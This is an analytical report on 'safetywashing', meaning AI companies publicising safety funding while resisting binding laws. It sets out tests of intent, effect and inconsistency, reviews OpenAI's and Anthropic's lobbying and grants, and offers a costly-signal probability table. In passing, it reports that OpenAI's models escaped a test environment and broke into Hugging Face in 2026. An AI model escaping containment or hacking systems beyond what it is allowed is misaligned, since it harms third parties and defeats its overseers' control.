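# Safetywashing: how to judge a company's safety funding against its stance on binding rules

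## What safetywashing means

Safetywashing is presenting work, money or claims in a way that overstates how much they contribute to safety. The word is related to greenwashing, and people apply it mainly to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). The most serious form of the charge is that a company publicises its safety work while resisting laws that would bind it. The charge is easy to make and hard to settle because funding research and lobbying are both legal, and the largest AI companies do both.

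OpenAI's actions in April 2026 illustrate what prompts accusations of safetywashing. On 6 April the company, which makes ChatGPT, invited applications for a Safety Fellowship, a pilot programme for outside researchers on topics such as safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse (OpenAI, 2026). By 10 April Tolomia (2026) had reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would exempt developers of the most advanced models from liability when their systems caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would extend to cases where AI helped someone make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, opposed the bill, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

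Fernandez put it a little too strongly. According to Tolomia, the protection would cover only companies that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. But it would still cover a company that was merely careless, and carelessness is the usual ground for suing over an accident.

The timing of the fellowship's announcement also drew suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that it came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. The New Yorker article might have influenced the choice of day, but the timing is only weak evidence of why the fellowship exists, because a programme with fixed dates and a list of priority areas was probably in preparation before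 the article came out.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Two days after the leak, Anthropic announced a fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, and more as the company grew. The New York Sun's *Anthropic Announces Fund for Public Good, Lobbies To Limit Guardrails* (2026) covered the fund and the bill together and described the fund as an attempt to burnish the company's credentials.

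That may be fair as a point about image, but it is less convincing as a case of safetywashing. Anthropic says the fund might, for example, help workers displaced by AI, and that the company's own safety research stays in-house. The draft bill was also a proposal for a binding rule, though its critics found it weak.

### Where the word comes from

The suffix in "safetywashing" comes from "whitewash", a paint used to cover dirty walls. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 for corporate claims of environmental virtue that mostly served profit. The standard example is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the environment, when doing so also cuts the hotel's laundry bill.

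The term "ethics washing" came next, and Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) credits it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that companies and governments had begun to treat ethics as the soft alternative to law, so that "ethics" was becoming the new name for industry self-regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. The company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed that on the British government. An abstract that The Living Library reproduces defines ethics washing as firms promoting ethics research and discourse "to defuse criticism and government regulation" without committing themselves to ethical behaviour.

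"Safetywashing" seems to have come into use around the same time, though the evidence is thin. A commenter who worked on AI ethics in 2018 recalled hearing the term a lot in that community, mostly on Twitter and perhaps in private chat channels, but gave no written examples from that year.

The version that spread dates from 1 July 2022, when Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. Scholl had searched for the term beforehand and found little. The post begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl traced the claim to a single book and warned that it could be misleading. The post then turns to a start-up that planned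 to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl thought the project would probably do more harm than good, but acknowledged not having spoken to anyone there.

The post takes a more nuanced view of greenwashing than the word usually suggests. Scholl guessed that the hotel notices do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who post them sincerely care. But Scholl also suspected that Chevron would care less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost it less, which implies that a good deed can be a response to the threat of law.

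In January 2023, a similar post followed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning. It gave more corporate examples, such as a company that picks whichever approach to safety is most convenient for it, or one that sets up a safety team, features it in the press and gives it little power. By the end of 2023, one regular LessWrong commenter was using the word "safetywashing" every week or two.

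### Three things people mean by it

Safetywashing most often means empty or token safety work that a company does for its reputation. Examples include a safety team with no power and a grant too small to pay for an answer to its research question. Good people can do such work without meaning to deceive anyone. In a comment under Scholl's post, a former trainee in the European Parliament described leaving a well-paid job for AI policy, then realising that the aim had been to do something that looked like contributing to safety, with a flimsy idea of how the work would make AI safer. Most of the trainee's colleagues seemed to be making the same mistake.

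Researchers also use the word for capability gains reported as safety gains. Scholl's start-up is an example. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) made this sense measurable by checking whether scores on safety tests simply rise as models become more capable.

In the remaining sense, a company uses safety activity to avoid binding rules by persuading legislators that the problem is already being dealt with. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, trace this tactic to 2018. Drawing on work by Rodrigo Ochigame, they describe how, after scandals and talk of regulation, AI companies steered the debate towards voluntary "ethical principles" and technical fixes such as "unbiased" facial recognition for the police. They see AI safety going the same way, and they call the result "anti-regulatory AI". Tech Policy Press makes the related charge of "grantwashing", in which token research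 grants help persuade policymakers to drop their calls for change.

The rest of this report is about this use of safety activity against binding rules. Token work and relabelled capability gains can be part of it, because a legislator who takes them at face value may conclude that a law is unnecessary, but neither is essential. Yew and Judge say explicitly that the technologies they discuss may protect people perfectly well. A company could pay for excellent research and then cite it as a reason not to legislate. The company would be overstating the research by claiming that it can replace a law.

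### Promises, laws and political money

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are well-known American examples. Lawmakers often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because that is easier to measure than what the models can do.

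A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce, while a binding rule is a law or regulation that a company can be penalized for breaking. Voluntary commitments can be worded loosely. For example, AI companies made a general commitment to the White House under President Biden to advance AI safety research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on these commitments, and to pass on this one a company only had to produce safety research or tools for it, which could include work it would have done anyway.

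In late September 2026, President Trump got six technology executives to sign a 308-word pact that asks the leading developers to adopt safety protocols and monitor their own work through in-house teams. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times, in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), that it was "no substitute for hard law". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* (2026), considered it real but modest progress. Both can be right, since a promise may improve a company's conduct for as long as the company finds it convenient. But companies do stop finding promises convenient. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) had described companies backing away from earlier ones.

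Binding rules on frontier AI in the United States have come mostly from the states. Congress has passed no general law on the subject, and a state may legislate where Congress has not. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI risks on the first day of his second term, and his administration later cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. So state legislatures are where a company's attitude to law becomes visible. A state bill has a label such as SB 53, short for Senate Bill 53, and becomes law if both chambers pass it and the governor does not veto it.

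SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI safety. OpenAI opposed it as a bill in 2025. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that by August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law. Its requests included having developers monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) adds that OpenAI now describes state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. A company's stance in one year is therefore a poor guide to its stance in the next, and any fair judgement should say when the company held each position.

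The main threat to state laws is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI regulation, but an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot strike down a state statute by itself, so the debate continues in Congress.

A company can support preemption without opposing safety rules. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where federal rules override state ones, and said Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and replies that the company's leaked draft was not such a standard. Support for preemption should be judged by what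 the national law would put in place of the state laws. A moratorium is the extreme case, because it would freeze state AI laws and might put nothing in their place.

Companies usually lobby alongside trade associations, which firms in an industry pay to represent their shared interests. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, have supported preemption of state AI laws. A member company can stay silent on a bill, or even sound friendly to it, while an association it funds argues against it.

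A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The most relevant one here, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 amid talk of $100 million in funding, the figure in the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* (2025). It opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave a combined $50 million. By October 2026 the group was spending on at least 48 congressional races.

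Brockman had also signed the White House pact for OpenAI. Charlie Blaettler, whose group exists to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. The accusation of safetywashing often depends on whether an executive's private donation counts as the company's position, which is open to dispute.

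### The complaint that the word is a club

Soon after the word spread, one reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post worried about how others would use it. Accusations of greenwashing can be checked against a factory's carbon emissions, the reader argued, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy, and works on biased or hateful outputs, is making AI safer by their own lights but could still be accused of safetywashing. The reader feared that people would use the word to attack anyone with different priorities. The post's author conceded the point but doubted that the right answers on climate or animal welfare are as settled as the comparison implied.

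In an earlier debate over corporate ethics-washing, Bietti (2020) argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that condemning the practice had led critics to trivialise ethics itself, as if moral philosophy were only a public relations tool. Critics of safetywashing would make a similar mistake if they dismissed all safety research that companies pay for.

The sensible response is to state the tests in advance. Wagner offered six criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law. Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote the 2024 benchmark study, recommended in the comments under Scholl's post that researchers attach a questionnaire to any paper claiming to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Another commenter had filled in similar forms as a psychology student and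 found that most people did what they wanted and then bent the answers to fit. The commenter added that nearly any AI paper can be made to sound helpful if described abstractly enough. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a standard form at least gives critics specific points to attack, whereas in conversation or a blog post researchers can choose to mention only what suits them.

The colleague has the stronger argument, provided that someone outside the company reads the form. The complaint is also much weaker when the subject is law. Judging whether a research agenda is the right one takes expertise that is itself in dispute, but anyone patient enough to check the dates can find out whether a company signed a letter against a bill and what it was saying about safety that month. People can still disagree about whether the bill was good, and a company may have honest reasons to oppose a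 bad one.

A judgement about a particular company therefore starts with what an accuser must show and what would clear the company. The next step is to examine the size and independence of its safety programme, then its record on bills, with dates, and the political money around it. After that, the questions are whether voluntary measures have delayed laws and whether grants have distorted research or expert advice. Promises to recruits need a separate check before anyone reaches a verdict on OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

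## What must be shown before the charge holds

An accuser has to show three things. First, the company has publicised a safety programme or made a public claim about safety. Second, it has opposed a binding rule or asked legislators to weaken one. Third, the two are linked in at least one of these ways: the safety work helped to prevent the rule, the company meant it to, or the company's statements about safety are inconsistent with its statements about the rule.

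Without a link between the safety funding and the opposition to binding rules, the accuser has shown only that a large company does two legal things. A company that fights a rule and never mentions safety is doing ordinary lobbying. A company that advertises a weak safety programme and fights no rule may deserve criticism for the programme, but not the charge of safetywashing.

Accusers often don't show a link between a company's support for safety and its opposition to binding rules. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen attacked a letter signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. The signatories warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and asked for more government investment to protect hospitals and water systems. Public Citizen called this hypocritical because, it said,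 the companies were fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Some of them may have been, but a company can want public money for hospital security and still think a liability bill is a bad one. With dozens of signatories, an accuser also has to make the case for each one.

### Intent, effect or plain inconsistency

Under a standard of intent, the accuser must show that people at the company used the safety work to avoid the rule. *AI-washing* (2025), a consumer research paper, also uses intent to define a related offence, in which an organisation deceptively overstates or understates its use of AI either to promote its products or to "stave off scrutiny or criticism".

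Most people take bad faith to mean bad intent, and requiring intent protects a company whose good work happens to be convenient. But intent is hard to prove. The memos that reveal a motive usually come out through lawsuits or leaks, often years later, and a large company rarely has a single motive. A researcher, a lobbyist and a chief executive can all want the same grant for different reasons. If everyone insisted on proof of intent, most companies would be cleared for lack of evidence, including some that had acted in bad faith.

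Yew and Judge examine how safety technology affects regulation, whatever a company's motive. They adapt a framework that the legal scholar Tim Wu used in 2003 to explain how file-sharing programs undermined copyright law. In their version, some technologies help a company escape existing laws, while others help it shape future ones. Yew and Judge put safety evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) in the second group, because these tests make the industry the technical authority and make voluntary promises look sufficient.

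Their evidence includes what companies told governments. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in response to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, that the immaturity of evaluation science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that governments should work on maturing the same science. In comments on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google argued that using more privacy-enhancing technologies, which protect the personal data a system processes, would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets. In these cases the companies themselves linked safety work to regulation, so the link does not have to be inferred.

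The effect standard suits a legislator, who has to decide on a bill and doesn't need to judge the company's motives. But it requires showing that the law came later or was weaker than it would have been without the programme, which is hard because bills fail for many reasons. The standard can also be harsh, since a company could do excellent research, describe it accurately and still fail because a senator drew a lazy conclusion from it. Meanwhile, a cynical company whose scheme did not work would be cleared.

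Plain inconsistency is the easiest of these standards to meet. The accuser compares two public statements and shows that the company could not honestly have made both. Suppose a company tells customers that its tests show a model is safe to release, and in the same month tells a committee that such tests are too immature for a law to rely on. Anyone can check both statements. The company might reasonably answer that a test can be good enough for engineers who revise it every few weeks and too rough for a statute that legislators may not revisit for ten years. But it should then be able to say what a mature test would look like.

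Judging firms by their consistency has the side effect of penalising candour. A firm that speaks openly about the dangers of its products is found inconsistent the first time it opposes a bill, while a firm that never warns anyone can oppose every bill without contradicting itself. Inconsistency is also weak evidence of what the safety programme was for.

The right standard of proof depends on how the accuser wants to use the verdict. Inconsistency between a company's safety funding and its stance on binding rules is enough for a journalist to question the company. A legislator deciding how much weight to give a voluntary programme needs evidence of effect. Anyone who writes that a company is deceiving the public needs evidence of intent or of a false statement of fact, both of which courts have long experience of testing.

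### What the law counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices business practices, has used the same test for deception since 1983 and restated it in an enforcement policy (FTC, 2016). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or buy. Where a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges what is reasonable from that group's point of view. The test does not require intent, so a company that sincerely believed its misleading claim would still have deceived people in the legal sense.

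The test covers only some safetywashing because it protects consumers, and a legislator reading a press release about a research fellowship is not acting as a consumer.

Kasky v. Nike (2002), a case about Nike's public defence of conditions in the factories that made its shoes, helps to distinguish commercial claims from speech on public issues. The California Supreme Court held that a business "must speak truthfully" when it makes factual claims about its own products or operations to promote its sales, but remains free to speak out on public issues. The Los Angeles Times' *Nike Can’t Just Say It, Court Rules* explained that speech can be commercial without being an advertisement if a commercial speaker addresses a commercial audience with facts of a commercial kind.

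When an AI company tells customers that "our safety team tests every model before release," it is making a factual claim about its operations, and that claim needs to be true. "This bill would hurt innovation" is an opinion on a public issue, even if it is self-serving. Consumer law can therefore punish a company for false claims about its safety programme, but it mostly doesn't cover using an honest programme to argue against a bill.

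On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a suit in San Francisco that looks at first like a test of all this. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under section 17200 of California's business code, the unfair competition law Kasky used against Nike. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits relied on warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could destroy civilisation. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reported that the nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

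But the plaintiffs are suing over the companies' conduct, not over false safety claims. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices they call unlawful, including "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work, which gives them a loss of their own to claim.

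The plaintiffs' case depends on the companies' warnings being true. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote the companies' talk of catastrophe and then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, a serious allegation against firms with large safety programmes. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the suit, said in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that the companies "must match their rhetoric with action". The suit therefore applies the inconsistency standard and also demands a freeze.

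The suit tests whether a court will hold a company's own warnings against it. If the plaintiffs win, companies will have a good reason to stop issuing warnings. A ruling against the plaintiffs would not clear anyone of safetywashing, because a judge could refuse a freeze for reasons unrelated to honesty. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case a day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

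State governments have brought much more relevant suits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs' complaint accuses the company of "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" under the state's deceptive trade practices law. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* adds that the state also wants the court to find the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance. On 14 October eight more attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when its design put children and other vulnerable people in danger. If these cases reach judgment, courts may have to decide whether a safety claim was misleading and whether it mattered to users, but they would not have to decide anything about OpenAI's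 lobbying.

### Innocent explanations and how to check them

A company accused of safetywashing usually has an explanation, and sometimes the explanation is true. We can test it by asking what the company would have done if the explanation were true but not if it were a cover story.

The simplest explanation for a company funding safety research while opposing a bill is that it objects to that bill and would accept another. That was Amodei's position on SB 1047, and the argument for it is strong. A hasty law can write a poor test into statute, divert researchers to paperwork and discredit the next attempt, and the people who build the models may be the first to notice. A sincere objector will criticise particular clauses, offer replacement wording before the vote and change its position when legislators accept it. Objections used as cover tend to be general. "The science is too young" can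 be used against any bill in any year, unless the company says what would make the science old enough. Anthropic's support for SB 53 a year later counts in its favour, though how much depends on what that bill required.

Some companies say they want one national rule instead of fifty state ones. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, called a uniform federal approach "preferable to a patchwork of state laws". After Florida asked a judge to put OpenAI's new models under outside oversight, the company's spokesman Drew Pusateri similarly said that OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The preference is reasonable in itself, since fifty definitions of a frontier model would be a nuisance and might not make anyone safer.

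The best check is what the company does while no national rule exists. Amodei's statement does well on this. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it offered no federal alternative, and backed the California bill, arguing that "we can't wait for Congress to act". A company using the argument for a national standard as cover would praise such a standard in state capitals and then find fault with every serious national bill in Washington.

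The company's departments may also disagree with each other. Commercial managers are glad to pay for safety research because it often makes a product more reliable, but an outside rule limits what those managers may do. The research and lobbying departments can each follow the company's interests without anyone having planned the combination. If they are acting separately, the lobbyists will make little use of the research, and some of the researchers will openly disagree with the lobbyists. If the research appears in every briefing for legislators, the departments are working together.

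Silence from the researchers is hard to interpret. The research group Palisade interviewed people from AI companies about extinction risk, and Mowshowitz noted that such interviews tend to be with former employees. Current employees face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. He also quoted Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from working on faster AI chips at Google because he thought AI was "already progressing too fast". A resignation like his is evidence of disagreement inside a company, but outsiders usually hear of the disagreement only after the person has left.

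A company may have changed its mind. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as Athrappully reported, and said that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is a good reason to drop an old objection to regulation. But an insincere company would drop it at the same moment, because it saw that legislators were about to act and wanted a say in the rules, so the date of the change proves little. Better evidence is whether the company asks for more than legislators were going to pass anyway, whether it still asks a year later, and what it gives up in the meantime. OpenAI did give something up. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that it paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold.

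Finally, defenders of a grant often say that the research is valuable whatever the motive. They may well be right, but this only answers the complaint that the programme is empty. It does not show that the company refrained from using the research to oppose a bill, because good research is more useful for that purpose than bad research. To find out whether the company used it that way, one has to read its testimony and letters to legislators.

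### The opposite charge

Other critics accuse AI companies of talking up the danger of AI to win rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to obey. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they govern.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

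The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies down and favour smaller ones. In the exchange that followed, Sacks compared a regulator for AI to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He has a real argument. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs less on a company with billions in revenue than on a start-up, and an approval process helps shield incumbents from competition. Sacks also thinks that such rules would leave powerful AI in very few hands, and that it is "too powerful to centralize".

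Amodei can point to SB 53, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and he says Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Kahn sided with him and repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that San Francisco's sandwich shops have more rules to follow than the leading AI companies do. Kahn conceded that food safety rules probably favour the big chains a little, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

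The exemption is a good answer about start-ups, but it does not cover the rivals that now worry American companies most, the makers of open-weight models, which anybody can download, run and modify. Many of the best of these models come from large Chinese firms. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe said that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that they "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting advantages over competitors, and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies had begun asking to slow frontier development just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. In her view they have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety".

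Users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over that request in September. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they accuse the companies of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered the same case. By November, plaintiffs had also sued the same companies for refusing to stop.

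Mowshowitz argues against the capture theory on the grounds that companies trying to profit from fear would not discourage their own staff from talking about the danger. This is decent evidence against the crude version of the theory, but weaker evidence against a subtler version in which the chief executive wants to decide how the company describes the danger and would rather not leave that to the engineers.

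A company seeking capture would support a bill that a company using safety work as cover would oppose. One company can do both with different bills, supporting a licence that would burden its rivals while fighting liability that would fall on itself. An accuser therefore needs to work out whom each rule would burden. If a company supports a rule that would burden it more than its competitors, capture doesn't easily explain that support.

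### How much an act reveals

A company can easily say it supports safety, so observers look for acts that would be hard to fake. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these costly signals, meaning statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without losing political standing, reputation or money.

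CSET distinguishes four ways of making a signal costly. A company ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, because breaking the promise would embarrass it. It sinks costs when it builds testing facilities and cannot get the money back. It takes on instalment costs when it accepts checks it must keep paying for. It takes on reducible costs when it pays up front but can recover the expense over time, as when work on making models easier to interpret also improves the product. CSET also warns that signals can be noisy and that companies may assess the costs differently from governments.

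An action is better evidence of a company's sincerity when it would be harder for a dishonest company than for an honest one, and this difference matters more than the total expense. A $10 million grant costs either company $10 million. A binding rule is harder on the dishonest company, because it has to give up things it was privately planning to do and the honest company was not.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 of 200 companies are sincere about safety, so a company picked at random has a 50% chance of being sincere. If 90 of the sincere companies and 80 of the insincere ones would fund an ordinary research grant, then 90 of the 170 funders, or 53%, are sincere. Knowing that a company would fund the grant therefore barely changes the estimate. If 50 of the sincere companies and only 10 of the insincere ones would back a particular binding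 rule, then 50 of the 60 backers, or 83%, are sincere.

The result depends entirely on the assumed rates, as the table shows. Every row starts from 50%.

| What the company does | Sincere companies that would do it | Insincere companies that would do it | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds an ordinary research grant | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Funds a large grant to critics who may publish what they like | 45% | 15% | 75% |
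| Backs a binding rule | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Backs a rule that has no chance of passing | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Backs a rule that would hurt its rivals more | 50% | 60% | 45% |

The last row expresses the capture argument in numbers. If insincere companies have more to gain from a rule than sincere ones do, observers should think less of a company that backs it.

Failing to back a good rule is weaker evidence than backing it, because half of the sincere companies in the example fail to back it too. The 140 companies that stay out include 50 sincere ones, so the chance that a company is sincere drops from 50% to 36% if it stays out. If it then announces an ordinary grant, the chance rises only to 38%, so in this example the grant does very little to make up for not backing the bill. Ten grants would raise the chance from 50% to 76% if each were independent evidence, but ten grants from one public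 relations budget are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The observer's starting estimate matters as well. Someone who began by giving a company a 20% chance of being sincere would move to 56% on seeing it back the binding rule in the third row, and to 22% on seeing the ordinary grant. Two fair-minded people who start from different estimates can therefore watch the same company do the same thing and still disagree about whether it is sincere.

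The arithmetic treats every company as either sincere or insincere, and Loke's description of mixed motives is probably nearer the truth. The arithmetic also bears only on intent, so a company with an 83% chance of being sincere may still have delayed a law.

Nobody has measured how often sincere and insincere companies fund safety research or support binding rules, but counting the companies that do each gives a rough idea. If nearly every large AI company pays for outside safety research, the insincere ones must be paying for it too, so one more fellowship is weak evidence of its funder's sincerity. Support for a bill that would cost the companies money is much stronger evidence if only a couple of them give it.

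## Measuring the safety programme

The mere existence of a safety programme reveals little, so outsiders need to find out its size and terms, which is mostly bookkeeping.

The first step is to list every programme and record who pays, how much, in what form, who picks the recipients and what the recipients may publish. It is easy to misidentify the payer. OpenAI's safety money, for example, comes from both the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns roughly a quarter of the company, and headlines tend to call both OpenAI. The table lists the company's own pledges to outside research and related projects over one year.

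| Announced | Purpose | Pledge | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI and mental health | Up to $2 million | $5,000 to $100,000 per project |
| January 2026 | Young people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | €500,000 | Open to NGOs and research organisations |
| February 2026 | UK Alignment Project | $7.5 million | A UK government institute picks the projects |
| August 2026 | Economic and social policy | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 projects of six months each |
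| September 2026 | AI and teenagers' development | $5 million | Up to $1 million per project |
| November 2026 | Research network on children's safety | $2 million | Researchers control their conclusions |

The cash comes to about $18 million, excluding the Safety Fellowship. By comparison, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports the safety nonprofit Redwood Research with a single $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

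Some of the $18 million isn't for safety research. One of the policy grants will pay researchers in Seoul to study how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government (The Korea Times, *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research*, 2026). OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) is partly for groups that help young people benefit from AI.

### Pledges, credits and relabelled money

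The amounts in the table are pledges, and "up to $2 million" would still be accurate if the company paid out $300,000. In a January 2026 update to *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had received more than 1,000 applications and notified the winners, but it did not name them or give a total. Researchers normally acknowledge their funders when they publish, so readers can reconstruct part of the list a year or two later.

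Credits, which let a researcher use the company's models without paying, need a separate column because they cost the company only what it spends running the models and can't be used to pay a research assistant. They also steer the recipient towards studying the company's product.

The largest pledge of this kind came in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support, for water utilities, community banks and other essential services. A water utility may be very glad of that, but most of the pledge is a discount on OpenAI's own products, and the discount's value depends on a list price that OpenAI sets.

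Safety funding can also include old spending under a new name. A company that moves an existing team under a safety heading enlarges its safety programme without adding any research. The test is whether the company would have spent the money anyway. Outsiders can rarely prove this, but they can look for the same sum in earlier announcements and check whether the company was already paying the recipients.

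### The mental health grants

OpenAI invited proposals on AI and mental health from 1 to 19 December 2025. Each award was to be between $5,000 and $100,000, paid by the company rather than the Foundation (OpenAI, 2025).

*Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) compares these awards with the 2024 median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918. OpenAI's largest award was a little under a sixth of that, and its smallest was less than 1%. The full $2 million would have paid for three median grants. Matias and Epps do not say whether the median covers one year or a whole project. If it covers one year, the gap is wider than they suggest.

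Whether a grant is too small depends on the question it funds. OpenAI gave nine sample topics, including how people in different cultures express distress, how a chatbot should adjust its tone for teenagers, and which slang its safeguards miss. A team could do useful work on slang for $100,000, but could not find out whether heavy chatbot use makes people ill, which takes a series of studies, large samples and access to patients. None of the sample topics covered that question, though OpenAI said applicants could propose others. The grants were probably large enough to answer OpenAI's questions but far too small to answer those of the families suing it.

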